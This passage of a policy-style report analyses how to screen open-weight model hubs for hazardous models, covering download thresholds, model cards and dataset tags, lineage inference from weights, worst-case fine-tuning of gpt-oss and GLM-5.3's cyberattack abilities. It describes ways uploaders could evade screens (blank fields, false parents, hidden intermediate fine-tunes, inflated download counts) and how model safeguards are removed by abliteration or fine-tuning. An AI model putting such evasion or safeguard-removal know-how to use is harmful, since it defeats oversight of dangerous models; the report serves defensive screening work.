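Defenders of a download threshold can reply that attackers also have trouble finding obscure models. An attacker faces the same millions of repositories as the screener, and Kahana and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of models get 15 downloads a month or fewer. A virology fine-tune with a meaningless name and an empty model card could go unnoticed for years. Most attackers would do better to start with a well-known model they know is strong.

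This reply is persuasive about an attacker who only browses, but less so about anyone with a reason to look further. An uploader can send associates a link, so they don't need to search. A stranger can search names and tags for words like "exploit" as easily as a screener can. Someone with rented computers could also test a whole family of models, since the search method Kahana and colleagues propose needs only 50 questions per model on average.

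Obscurity therefore protects best when neither a model's name nor its card reveals what it does, and none of the uploader's friends know either. A screener is also unlikely to find such a model without a lot of effort. When an obscure model has a suggestive name, an attacker can find it too, so a low download count is no reason to skip it. Screeners should also be careful with their results, because a public list of dangerous but little-known models would help attackers find them.

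### A threshold of 200 downloads

Screening only models with at least 200 lifetime downloads would exclude about 2.53 million repositories and leave 426,000, based on the summer figures. If only half of models fall below 200 downloads, as the spring report estimates, nearly 1.5 million would remain. The rule would save substantial work in either case, but the second workload is about three and a half times the first, which is too much uncertainty to budget for.

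How many hazardous models the rule misses depends on whether they are more popular than other models. The hypothetical hub has 300 hazardous models among three million. If they attract downloads like any other model, the rule keeps 14.4 per cent of them, or 43, and discards 257. One in 10,000 of the remaining models is hazardous, the same as before, so the rule does no better than picking repositories at random. If 90 per cent of the hazardous models pass the threshold, 270 remain among 432,000, or one in 1,600. That would be a useful first stage, but there is little evidence that hazardous models are so much more popular. Copies with their safeguards removed are often popular, but they can inherit their parent models' ratings.

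A threshold of 200 downloads is too low for a screener who cares only about reach. The top 44,000 repositories already account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, and lowering the threshold to 200 adds some 380,000 repositories but at most 0.8 per cent of downloads. Screening only the top 44,000 would take about a tenth of the work.

Every new upload starts at zero, so the rule also delays screening, and up to 200 downloads take place before anyone examines the model. The delay is trivial for a prominent release. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) tracked fifteen notable models released in June and July, which together had 4.3 million downloads over 30 days, not counting other people's copies. They averaged about 287,000 each, and at a steady pace such a model would pass 200 in half an hour. A model with 100 downloads a week qualifies after two weeks. One with 15 a month would need more than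 13 months, and many such models will never reach 200, because engagement with a model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report.

People could also manipulate the count. An uploader could leave out config.json to keep a model below the threshold, and anyone who has the parent model could usually use its copy instead. A prankster could fill the screener's queue by running a script that sends HEAD requests to push thousands of harmless models above the threshold.

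Using download counts to order the queue would do less harm than using them to decide which models enter it. A screener could add up downloads across each model and its copies, test the models with the fastest-growing totals first, and still add a model with three downloads to the queue if its name or model card raised concern.

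## Model cards and training-data tags as filters

Model cards and tags contain the uploader's own description of a model, which can give clues to what it can do. After download counts, which show how far a model has spread, they are the easiest information to collect, because a screener can gather them for a whole hub without running any models. They are useful for finding models whose makers want an audience, but much less useful for finding abilities that a maker would rather not mention.

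### The fields and their bearing on hazard

Hugging Face's *Building a model card* gives an example of a card's header with three entries: "fr" for language, "mit" for licence and "oscar" for dataset. The hub uses these entries to list the model, camembert-base, as French, available under the MIT licence and trained on a dataset called Oscar. The uploader supplies the entries, and the hub doesn't check them against the weights.

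| Field | Who fills it in | Possible bearing on hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Often the hub, from the configuration file | Separates text generators from, say, speech recognisers |
| Library | Uploader or software; otherwise the hub guesses from the files | A specialist biology library would be a strong hint |
| Licence | Uploader | Very little |
| Datasets | Uploader or training software | The most direct clue to new knowledge |
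| Language | Uploader | Almost none |
| Base model | Uploader or training software | Indicates the ability the model started with |
| Free tags | Uploader | Words such as "virology", "exploit" or "uncensored" |
| "Not for all audiences" | Uploader | Marks sensitive content, which is often sexual |

Few uploaders use the "Not for all audiences" tag, although it looks like a ready-made warning label. Hugging Face staff sometimes ask for it after a model is uploaded, as lunarflu did on one model's page in *Add "Not for all audiences" (NFAA, similar to NSFW) tag to model*. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 such models on the hub and found the tag on only 16.5 per cent of them.

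Licences are no better for screening. Some forbid dangerous uses, but a fine-tune may not keep its parent's restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of fine-tunes have a different licence from their parent, usually a less restrictive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

Searching the free text of model cards for hazard-related terms would mostly flag harmless or well-studied models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models for terms based on a US government list of AI risks. They found terms about information security for 288 models and terms about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256. Models from Meta and Google tended to have more of these safety terms and Qwen models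 fewer, so the terms mainly reflect which companies write about safety. Searching for weapons terms would flag about half of these models, and it would be more likely to flag a model whose developer reported testing for weapons knowledge than one whose developer had never tested.

### How much uploaders fill in

Uploaders did not have to provide a model card when *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) examined the hub. Estimates conflict on how many models have one. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67 per cent of their 1.86 million models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) say in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60 per cent of models have no card, but elsewhere in the paper they put the figure at over 50 per cent.

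Growth of the hub can't explain the difference. Horwitz and colleagues described a hub of about 1.5 million models, so even their lower figure implies at least 750,000 without a card. Laufer and colleagues counted a larger hub and found only about 613,000 without a card. The 60 per cent figure is probably out of date, because Horwitz and colleagues took it from earlier papers. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites another early analysis, by Liang and colleagues, that also found cards for fewer than half of models. Laufer and colleagues' count is better because they requested the card of every model in their snapshot, but it is generous because it includes cards as short as 11 characters.

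Nearly all the models in their family trees have cards, partly because uploaders declare a model's parent in its card's header. But a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of some 5,000 characters. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear only on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, the derivatives most likely to have learned something new.

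Rarely downloaded models tend to have worse cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that scored documentation from 0 to 5 and found better cards among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the bottom 1,000. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found no relation between downloads and the number of safety terms, but 498 of those 500 had a card of some kind. A screener who used both a download threshold and a card search would therefore tend to miss the same models with each.

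The dataset field is filled in even less often. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of 1,922,385 models in August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", along with their ancestors. Of the 152,246 models that remained, they could link about 26 per cent to an identifiable dataset, counting datasets listed by an ancestor. The share for the whole hub is probably lower, because less popular models tend to have worse cards.

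Coverage was better in another sample of relatively popular models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent of the hub. It found a named dataset for 39 per cent, a licence for 73 per cent and some assessment of safety risks for 10 per cent. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. That last result may be partly due to the software used in the study, which also found no statement of intended use for any of the models. This is hard to believe, because Hugging Face asks every uploader for one.

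Even a completed dataset field can be uninformative. Laufer and colleagues report that the most common entry on the hub is "imagefolder", a generic name that Hugging Face's data-loading software uses for any folder of pictures.

### Searching for models that advertise

Many uploaders are quite open about having removed a model's safeguards. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes the search that this AI security firm made for such models. Its researchers compiled 43 terms that strongly suggest removed safeguards and 12 that do so only in context, with Chinese and Japanese equivalents among them. They searched the hub's models and datasets for these terms and added everything published by 15 prolific producers. The search covered January 2024 to early March 2026 and returned 17,727 candidate repositories. A language model, GPT-5, then sorted the candidates:

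| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Compressed copies of models without safeguards | 8,164 |
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

GPT-5 thus kept 12,360 repositories, or about 70 per cent. Two-thirds of those were compressed copies, which can take their rating from the original.

The 70 per cent is a rough estimate of the search's precision, because GPT-5 made a single pass and, as 10a Labs acknowledges, nobody compared its answers with human judgements. The figure also combines the keyword results with the producers' full catalogues, which may have had a different share of false positives. The search gives no estimate of recall, since even a thousand models without safeguards, uploaded under neutral names and with blank cards, would not have changed any figure in the table.

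Lin and colleagues tested a keyword search on 2,436 models that they had labelled from the models' descriptions, half as uncensored and half as moderated. They reported a precision of 82.6 per cent and a recall of 74.2 per cent. Both figures appear to be averages over the two halves, since the recall is identical to the overall accuracy. The recall therefore does not show that the search missed a quarter of the uncensored models. At least 866 of the 1,218 uncensored models were tagged "Uncensored", and a keyword search could hardly have missed those. The figures best fit a search that caught nearly all the uncensored models and wrongly flagged about half of the moderated ones.

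The paper's own method also used the links between models, parent models and datasets, and it scored about 99 per cent on both measures. It still made some mistakes, such as labelling Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, a moderated model, as uncensored because the card included a disclaimer about risky output. The larger problem is that most of the uncensored models in the test set carried the tag, so the test can't show how well either method finds untagged ones.

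Uncensored models are easy to find because their makers want people to find them. Hugging Face advises uploaders to add extra tags so that a repository turns up in searches, and a person looking for an uncensored model will probably type "uncensored". An uploader who left the word out would lose much of this audience. According to 10a Labs, one account that published 936 compressed copies chose its models by such keywords. Someone who trains a hazardous model for a few associates doesn't need to attract other users, so they don't have this reason to tag it.

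Keyword searches therefore work best on models with their safeguards removed. These models least need their own evaluation, because removing safeguards adds no ability, so the searches mostly produce a list of parent models to test.

### From training data to ability

A screener looking for new abilities would check the dataset field, which can reveal what the rest of the card omits. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose card gave no information about safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful material. When they tested the model, it complied with 93 per cent of harmful requests. Removing all the datasets from their method lowered its accuracy only from 98.9 to 98.3 per cent, which suggests that such cases are uncommon or leave other traces. Compliance reflects willingness, however, and whether a dataset can predict ability is a separate question.

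The most developed attempt to answer it concerns biology. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose grading data by what an AI model could be expected to learn from it. They define five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL):

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
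| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei) |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics |

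Evidence that data matters in this way comes from Evo 2, a model trained on genome sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal then fine-tuned it on sequences from human viruses. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting held-out human-virus sequences and at a related task involving variants of the Covid virus. These results support using a dataset as a reason to test a model. They don't show that the fine-tuned model would materially help anyone cause harm, which a full evaluation would have to establish.

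Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels a set of hypotheses. They assume that a model learns abilities closely related to the information in its data, and that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for the most worrying abilities. But they acknowledge that several existing models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. If larger models can infer from BDL-1 data what they were expected to learn only from BDL-3 data, the grades will be too low.

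The proposal is meant to control access to new data before developers can train on it, but a screener could adapt it. An expert would grade each dataset on the hub, and each model would take the highest grade among the datasets that it or its ancestors list. The work looks manageable. Jewitt and colleagues found 12,514 distinct dataset names among the models with at least one like and their ancestors, and matched 10,193 of them to a dataset on the hub. At ten minutes per dataset, one person could grade the matched datasets in about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. Obscure datasets may take longer, since *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites a finding that only 7.9 per cent of datasets with no downloads had documentation.

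A high grade would still produce false alarms, because a model that identifies viruses in hospital samples needs much the same data as a dangerous one. The scheme also covers only pathogens. A similar scale for hacking would be harder to draw up, because models can learn many of the relevant skills from ordinary programming data, and a developer who trains a model on automatically marked exercises may never publish a dataset.

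### A fine-tune with a private dataset

Suppose someone fine-tunes a strong open-weight language model on a private collection of virology records and uploads it as "assistant-v2". The hub infers from the configuration file that the task is text generation. The training software adds the library and parent model to the metadata and writes a short model card. The uploader selects English and the Apache 2.0 licence, and either leaves the dataset field blank or enters "notes-2026", which matches no dataset on the hub.

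A keyword search would miss this model, and an expert would have no dataset to grade. The only reason on the model card to look further is the parent model, which thousands of harmless fine-tunes may share.

The screener needs a rule for blank fields, and neither obvious choice works. If blanks count as BDL-0, this model passes. Flagging every blank as suspicious would catch too many repositories. Of the more popular models that Erfan and colleagues studied, 61 per cent named no dataset, and even if the whole hub were that well documented, the rule would flag nearly two million repositories.

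A blank field is also very weak evidence that a model is hazardous. Suppose nine in ten models on the hub have a blank field. Even if every hazardous model had one, a blank would multiply the odds that a model is hazardous by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that raises the chance to about 1 in 9,000. If only 61 per cent of models had a blank field, the multiplier would be at most 1.65. A name that can't be matched might deserve more suspicion, but nearly a fifth of the names that Jewitt and colleagues collected could not be matched, perhaps often for ordinary reasons such as a missing account name.

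### If tags triggered tests

Uploaders now gain visibility from honest tags and lose very little. That would change if certain tags led to a test, and perhaps to a delay or removal. A virologist whose harmless model was held for a month because its card mentioned influenza would leave the word out next time. Makers of uncensored models would be slower to drop their labels because they need the audience, but they could switch to new slang. An uploader with something to hide would leave the field blank, as most uploaders already do.

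Civitai, a hub known for image-generating models, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate the likeness of real people after it changed its policy. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that uploaders got around the change by reposting thousands of these models on Hugging Face. The reporter traced them using a spreadsheet of the deleted models that two researchers had compiled while studying Civitai.

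Hugging Face could make some fields compulsory. Horwitz and colleagues believe that forcing people to document their models is "doomed to fail", and compare it to code documentation, which everyone recommends but few people write. An audit of licences gives some support to this view. Jewitt and colleagues examined models labelled with one of three permissive licences, each of which requires the full licence text to accompany the work, and found that 95.8 per cent lacked the text.

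This is a good argument against expecting compulsory fields to produce full and accurate cards. It is weaker against requiring an answer to a narrow question, such as whether the uploader trained the model on data about human pathogens. Honest uploaders could answer in seconds, and if a test exposed a false answer, the hub would have a clear reason to remove the model, which a blank optional field doesn't provide. Training software could also record the dataset automatically, which would be more reliable than relying on memory, although an uploader could still edit the entry. Many uploaders would truthfully answer "private", since companies often train on confidential data, and the screener would need another way to choose among those models.

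New rules would also do little for the three million repositories already on the hub. But uploaders wrote the existing cards when no tag led to a test, so they had no reason to omit tags to avoid one. Anyone planning to screen by tags should copy the hub's metadata before announcing the plan, because uploaders could change their tags afterwards.

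## Lineage: what a parent tells about its derivatives

The only informative entry on the model card for "assistant-v2", the virology fine-tune, was the name of its parent. A derivative starts with all its parent's capabilities, so one full expert evaluation of the parent might cover many of its derivatives, potentially thousands. This requires knowing each derivative's parent, and it works only to the extent that derivatives resemble their parents in hazardous capabilities.

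### Declared parents

Horwitz and colleagues found in 2025 that uploaders had named a parent for fewer than 30 per cent of models. At that rate, fewer than 960,000 of October's 3.19 million repositories would have a declared parent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent to declare, but a blank field doesn't distinguish them from undeclared derivatives.

Declared links can also be broken. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 no longer existed on the hub. One of the missing models, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had 3,038 references.

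An uploader could also lie about a model's lineage. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, describe people who hide a model's origin by deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it over several generations, and others who claim a false parent–child link to gain credit. If verdicts passed from parent to child, the maker of a hazardous fine-tune would have a new reason to lie, because naming a parent that experts had cleared would get the model past the screen.

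Shang and colleagues propose a way to check a claim that one model (the child) was derived from another (the parent). They build a third model with weights θ0 + θP − θC, where θP is the parent's weights, θC is the child's, and θ0 is the parent's weights before its own training. If the claim is true, the responses of the child and the third model should together account for the parent's. The check depends on evidence such as θ0, which usually only the parent's developer has, so it suits an ownership dispute better than a search of three million repositories.

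### Finding an undeclared parent

When an uploader names no parent, a screener can look for one by comparing weights. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's, while two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. Horwitz and colleagues used this fact to build a procedure that can map the parent-child links in a whole collection of models.

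It first reduces each model to the weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons, which speeds up the comparison and barely affects accuracy. The distance between models i and j is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding weights:

D = ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Standard clustering software then groups models that are close together into families. Within each family, the procedure looks for a model's parent only among models with earlier dates. This rule is safe because the parent came first in 99.73 per cent of the more than 400,000 declared parent-child pairs that the researchers checked.

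An exact re-upload has a distance of zero from the original, so it could be mistaken for the parent of all the original's children. The procedure therefore keeps one copy as a possible parent and assumes that the rest have no children. It also assumes that quantised models have no children, since 99.41 per cent of those on the hub have none, because developers prefer to fine-tune the original, which is more accurate than the quantised version.

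Even without copies, the closest model is not always the parent. If a developer trains ten versions of one parent with slightly different settings, these siblings may be closer to each other than to the parent. Another developer may save a model repeatedly during one long training run, producing a chain in which each model is the child of the one before. To tell these patterns apart, the procedure takes a model's five nearest neighbours and checks whether the closest in weights are also the closest in time. If so, it assumes a chain and picks the nearest earlier model as the parent. Otherwise, it assumes siblings and picks the oldest of the near neighbours. For merges, it relies on the model card, because popular merging software automatically lists the parents there.

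The procedure found the right parent for 79 per cent of the models descended from Qwen2.5-0.5B, 80 per cent of those from Llama-3.2-1B and 85 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion 2. Assigning every model to the parent with the most children was right for only 15, 25 and 37 per cent respectively. Without the rule about quantised models, accuracy in the Llama family fell to 37 per cent.

The researchers had simplified these collections. To limit downloading, they kept at most three childless models per parent, which left hundreds of models instead of tens of thousands. They also removed from the answer key any model that failed to download. The key came from declared parents, so the accuracy may be different for models whose uploaders don't declare one, which are the models a screener would use the procedure for.

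An intermediate model that was never uploaded is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a general model on virology papers, keeps the result private, trains it further on everyday conversation and uploads only the final version. At best, the procedure will link the upload directly to the general model, with no record of the virology training.

Errors also accumulate over generations. In a sample of more than 314,000 models, Horwitz and colleagues found that 55 per cent of language models were one step from their family's original model, while over 5 per cent were at least five levels deep. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, a five-step ancestry has about a 33 per cent chance of being entirely correct (0.8⁵). But most wrong links probably stay within the family, so a screener would usually still know which original model a derivative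 came from.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers a model's parent without access to weights, using only the probability that each model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and models descended from the fine-tuned one retain the increase. A parent and child should therefore differ only on the task used to train the child. The main method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models when it used the actual training examples, but for only 56 per cent when it used similar ones. Random guessing would be right for 13 to 17 per cent.

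The researchers tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. They assumed that no generation was missing, that the trees contained no merges, and that they knew the original model and every task used in training. Hubs rarely meet these conditions, but they do make the weights public. On the same small trees, comparing weights recovered every link but did not show which of the two linked models was the parent. On a hub, the upload dates would usually show that.

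### Predicting a score from relatives

A screener can use a family tree of models to estimate an untested model's score from its tested relatives. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on about 17,500 models in the Mistral-7B family, of which only about 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. They predicted each model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest tested relatives, measuring distance in steps along the tree. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the tree. Using only the nearest relative gave an average error of 3.2 points.

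That error is small, given that less than 2 per cent of the family had scores, but the scores came from model cards. If someone lightly edits a model and copies its parent's card, the two scores will match even if the models' capabilities differ. The researchers could also only measure the error on models with known scores, which may not be typical of the other 17,200.

A low average error can also hide the misses that matter most in a hazard screen. Averaging the scores of a model's relatives works because most relatives are alike, but it fails on a model that differs from them, which is the kind the screener is looking for. Suppose a model's relatives score about 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, but the model itself would score 80 because it was trained on virology papers. The prediction will still be about 40. If one model in a thousand is like this, the 40-point error adds only 0.04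 points to the average error. Such outliers exist. Kahana and colleagues found strong fine-tunes that are rarely downloaded.

Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, tested a method that can learn that a model differs from its family. They used 2,934 models from a public leaderboard, including merges. The method gives each model u a list of numbers mᵤ and each test question i a list xᵢ, then predicts the chance of a correct answer as σ(mᵤ · xᵢ), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. It adjusts the lists to fit the answers already known, while keeping this penalty small:

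½ Σ Aᵤᵥ ‖mᵤ − mᵥ‖²

Here Aᵤᵥ is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty brings the estimates for related models closer together, but a model's own answers can still move its estimate away from theirs.

Across all the models, the new method's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with actual scores. Averaging over relatives gave 0.52, and a method that used size, architecture and model type but no lineage gave 0.26. Within the family of Qwen2.5-7B, the new method reached 0.72, but with only 18 test models the true figure could be from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even a correlation of 0.72 leaves nearly half of the variation in scores unexplained.

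The results by subject are more useful to a screener. Within the Qwen family, averaging the scores of a model's relatives predicted its score on graduate-level science questions moderately well (0.43) but its instruction-following poorly (0.18). Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following substantially, while specialist knowledge stays closer to the parent's. This supports applying a parent's verdict to its derivatives, because making a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge. But most of these developers were presumably not trying to teach their models specialist science, and a developer who was could get a different result.

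### How 11,598 uncensored models got their label

Lin and colleagues used family links to find uncensored models. They first collected 17,104 language models, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored", along with 41 well-known model names. Of these, 11,598 were uncensored, or about two-thirds, which isn't surprising given the search terms. They describe the 11,598 as a discovery among more than 700,000 models on the hub, but they classified far fewer than that and didn't estimate how many uncensored models the rest of the hub contains.

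The researchers linked each model to its parents and training datasets, and converted its description into a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each of a model's neighbours, then combined their lists with the model's own. A model with an uninformative card could therefore get its label from a better-documented parent.

Spreading labels along the links alone classified 87 per cent of the labelled models correctly, and a language model that read each model's metadata got 85 per cent right. The full method reached 99 per cent, which suggests that links and descriptions contain different information. These results don't isolate what the links contribute, however, because the language model wasn't trained on the labelled examples and the paper reports no run of the full network without any links.

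The 11,598 models are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because about three-quarters are compressed copies. Some never had safeguards to remove, including the most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original base model that its developer released without them.

To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful requests to twelve models made by each of four methods, and to their parents. The table shows how often the models complied.

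| How the derivative was made | Parents complied | Derivatives complied |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or other training on uncensored data | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression, mostly quantisation | 72% | 68% |

Compression barely changed models' willingness to comply, while training and abliteration changed it substantially. The merges seem close to their parents on average, but the average obscures differences between the parents. One merge complied with 58 per cent of requests, while its two parents complied with 85 and 47 per cent. The researchers picked these derivatives from models already labelled uncensored, so the table can't show how often a merge with one uncensored parent ends up moderated.

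### When a verdict carries over

The table measures willingness, but similar reasoning applies to ability. A screener can nearly always apply the parent's verdict to a quantised copy, as long as the card names the real parent. The screener can check the parentage by converting the copy back to full precision and comparing its weights with the parent's. Simple quantisation should move no weight by more than half a rounding step, but some methods also adjust the weights to compensate for rounding, so the check needs some tolerance.

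A verdict of "hazardous" may be slightly too harsh for a heavily compressed copy, especially on long tasks. If an attack takes 30 steps and compression lowers the success rate of each step from 98 to 96 per cent, the chance of completing all 30 falls from 55 to 29 per cent. The copy is less capable, but that doesn't make it harmless.

A similar comparison can test whether a model labelled "abliterated" has only been abliterated. In its basic form, abliteration changes the weights in a simple, recognisable pattern. If the weights differ from the parent's in a more complicated way, someone has probably trained the model as well, and the screener should treat it as a fine-tune.

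A parent's hazardous verdict should carry over to its fine-tunes by default. Further training can erode old skills, but the screener gains little by proving that a particular fine-tune is now harmless when the parent is still available. A harmless verdict should carry over only if the screener knows what the fine-tuning data was and that data had no bearing on the hazard. The verdict would carry over to a fine-tune on cooking recipes, for example, but not to one on a private dataset like "assistant-v2".

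A harmless verdict on the parents is least reliable for a merge, because two harmless parents can have complementary skills. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then writing code to exploit it. One parent succeeds at the first task 60 per cent of the time and at the second 5 per cent, and the other parent has the opposite strengths. If the two tasks are independent, each parent completes the attack 3 per cent of the time. A merge that succeeded at each task 40 per cent of the time would be worse than the better parent at each, but it would complete the attack 16 per cent of the time. Nobody can be sure which skills a merge will keep, so it shouldn't inherit a harmless verdict.

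### Testing the parent at its worst

Experts can try to make a parent as dangerous as possible before testing it, instead of testing it as released. If even that version is harmless, the verdict should cover many more of the parent's derivatives. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set out to match an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

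They first trained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises with a browser and a command line.

They compared both with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version improved considerably, partly because it had stopped refusing. It scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. Across four outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average. The hacking version improved little and stayed below o3 on every test. In simulated computer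 networks, neither model completed any task without hints.

The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to the biological capability already available. The comparison probably overstated how much it added, because they didn't give the other models the same harmful training. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Few people who upload fine-tunes have OpenAI's expertise or millions of dollars to spend, so this result is a much better basis than a test of the released model for extending a harmless verdict on gpt-oss to an ordinary fine-tune of it. But the result is a lower bound on how capable gpt-oss can become, because it shows how far one team got with the data, methods and tools of summer 2025. A derivative made with better ones could be more capable.

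Better data is an obvious possibility. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as small and incomplete, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They have some evidence that more biology data wouldn't bring quick gains, since gpt-oss was trained on about half as much of it as OpenAI's o4-mini but did about as well on biology tests. However, this compares only two models, and a virologist's private laboratory records would contain different information from the general biology data that OpenAI reduced.

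Later training methods are a bigger problem for the inference, because most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came mainly from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools and abandoned promising approaches. A later fine-tune that made it a more persistent and better-organised assistant could therefore also make it a better hacker, even without security data.

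Tools can change a model's results even when its weights stay the same. The tests used a simple browser and command line, although earlier research had found that software that tracks progress and divides work among several agents can improve performance. Repeated attempts also help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts would be easy to notice on a live network, but not on an attacker's own computer, where the attacker could search a copy of the target software for flaws. A verdict that a model is harmless even in the worst case should therefore list the data and tools used to reach it, and should be renewed when general methods improve.

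### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

A verdict on a model can quickly go out of date, as two recent models show. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 8 July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Five weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Xu's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", which is the training done after the base model's initial training.

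The two are therefore siblings, but their abilities differ sharply. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's study, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on a test of taking full control of open-source programs, while GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent of 100 tasks. That is a small number of successes, but GLM-5.3 also more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for known browser flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and its ability to exploit them rose as well, which the company didn't intend.

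Applying the July verdict to every later model built on the same base would have been a mistake for GLM-5.3. This is stronger evidence against reusing a parent's ordinary evaluation for its derivatives than against reusing a worst-case one, because testers who had trained GLM-5.2 hard on finding flaws might have seen the same jump. Z.ai also has far more resources than most uploaders. But a screener can't dismiss GLM-5.3 as atypical, because its weights are public and other people are already making copies.

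The parent's own ability determines whether those copies are hazardous. The Anthropic study itself, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its success rate on ExploitBench was 12 per cent, close to the 14 per cent that Vonk gives for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of such abilities. In one session, a researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown ones and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

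Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its judgement of Z.ai's safety deserves some caution. But Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, in its own assessment published twelve days earlier, ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The model's safeguards make little difference to this verdict. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and Vonk puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200. A screener can therefore rate an "uncensored" GLM-5.3 as hazardous without evaluating it separately. The same is true of a quantised version. Even if compression halved the success rate on ExploitBench to 6 per cent, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

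Fine-tunes of GLM-5.3 should get the same cyberattack rating as their parent unless someone shows that they have lost the ability. That rating doesn't cover biology, so a derivative trained on virology data would still need its own biology test.

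## Short automated tests and what their scores can show

Experts can't fully evaluate every fine-tune that model cards and lineage leave in doubt. A proxy evaluation is a short automated test whose score should predict the result of a full evaluation. It can serve as the second filter, after names, tags and lineage.

A screener can give the model multiple-choice questions, have another model mark its written answers, or inspect its weights and internal activity without reading any answers.

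### Multiple-choice questions

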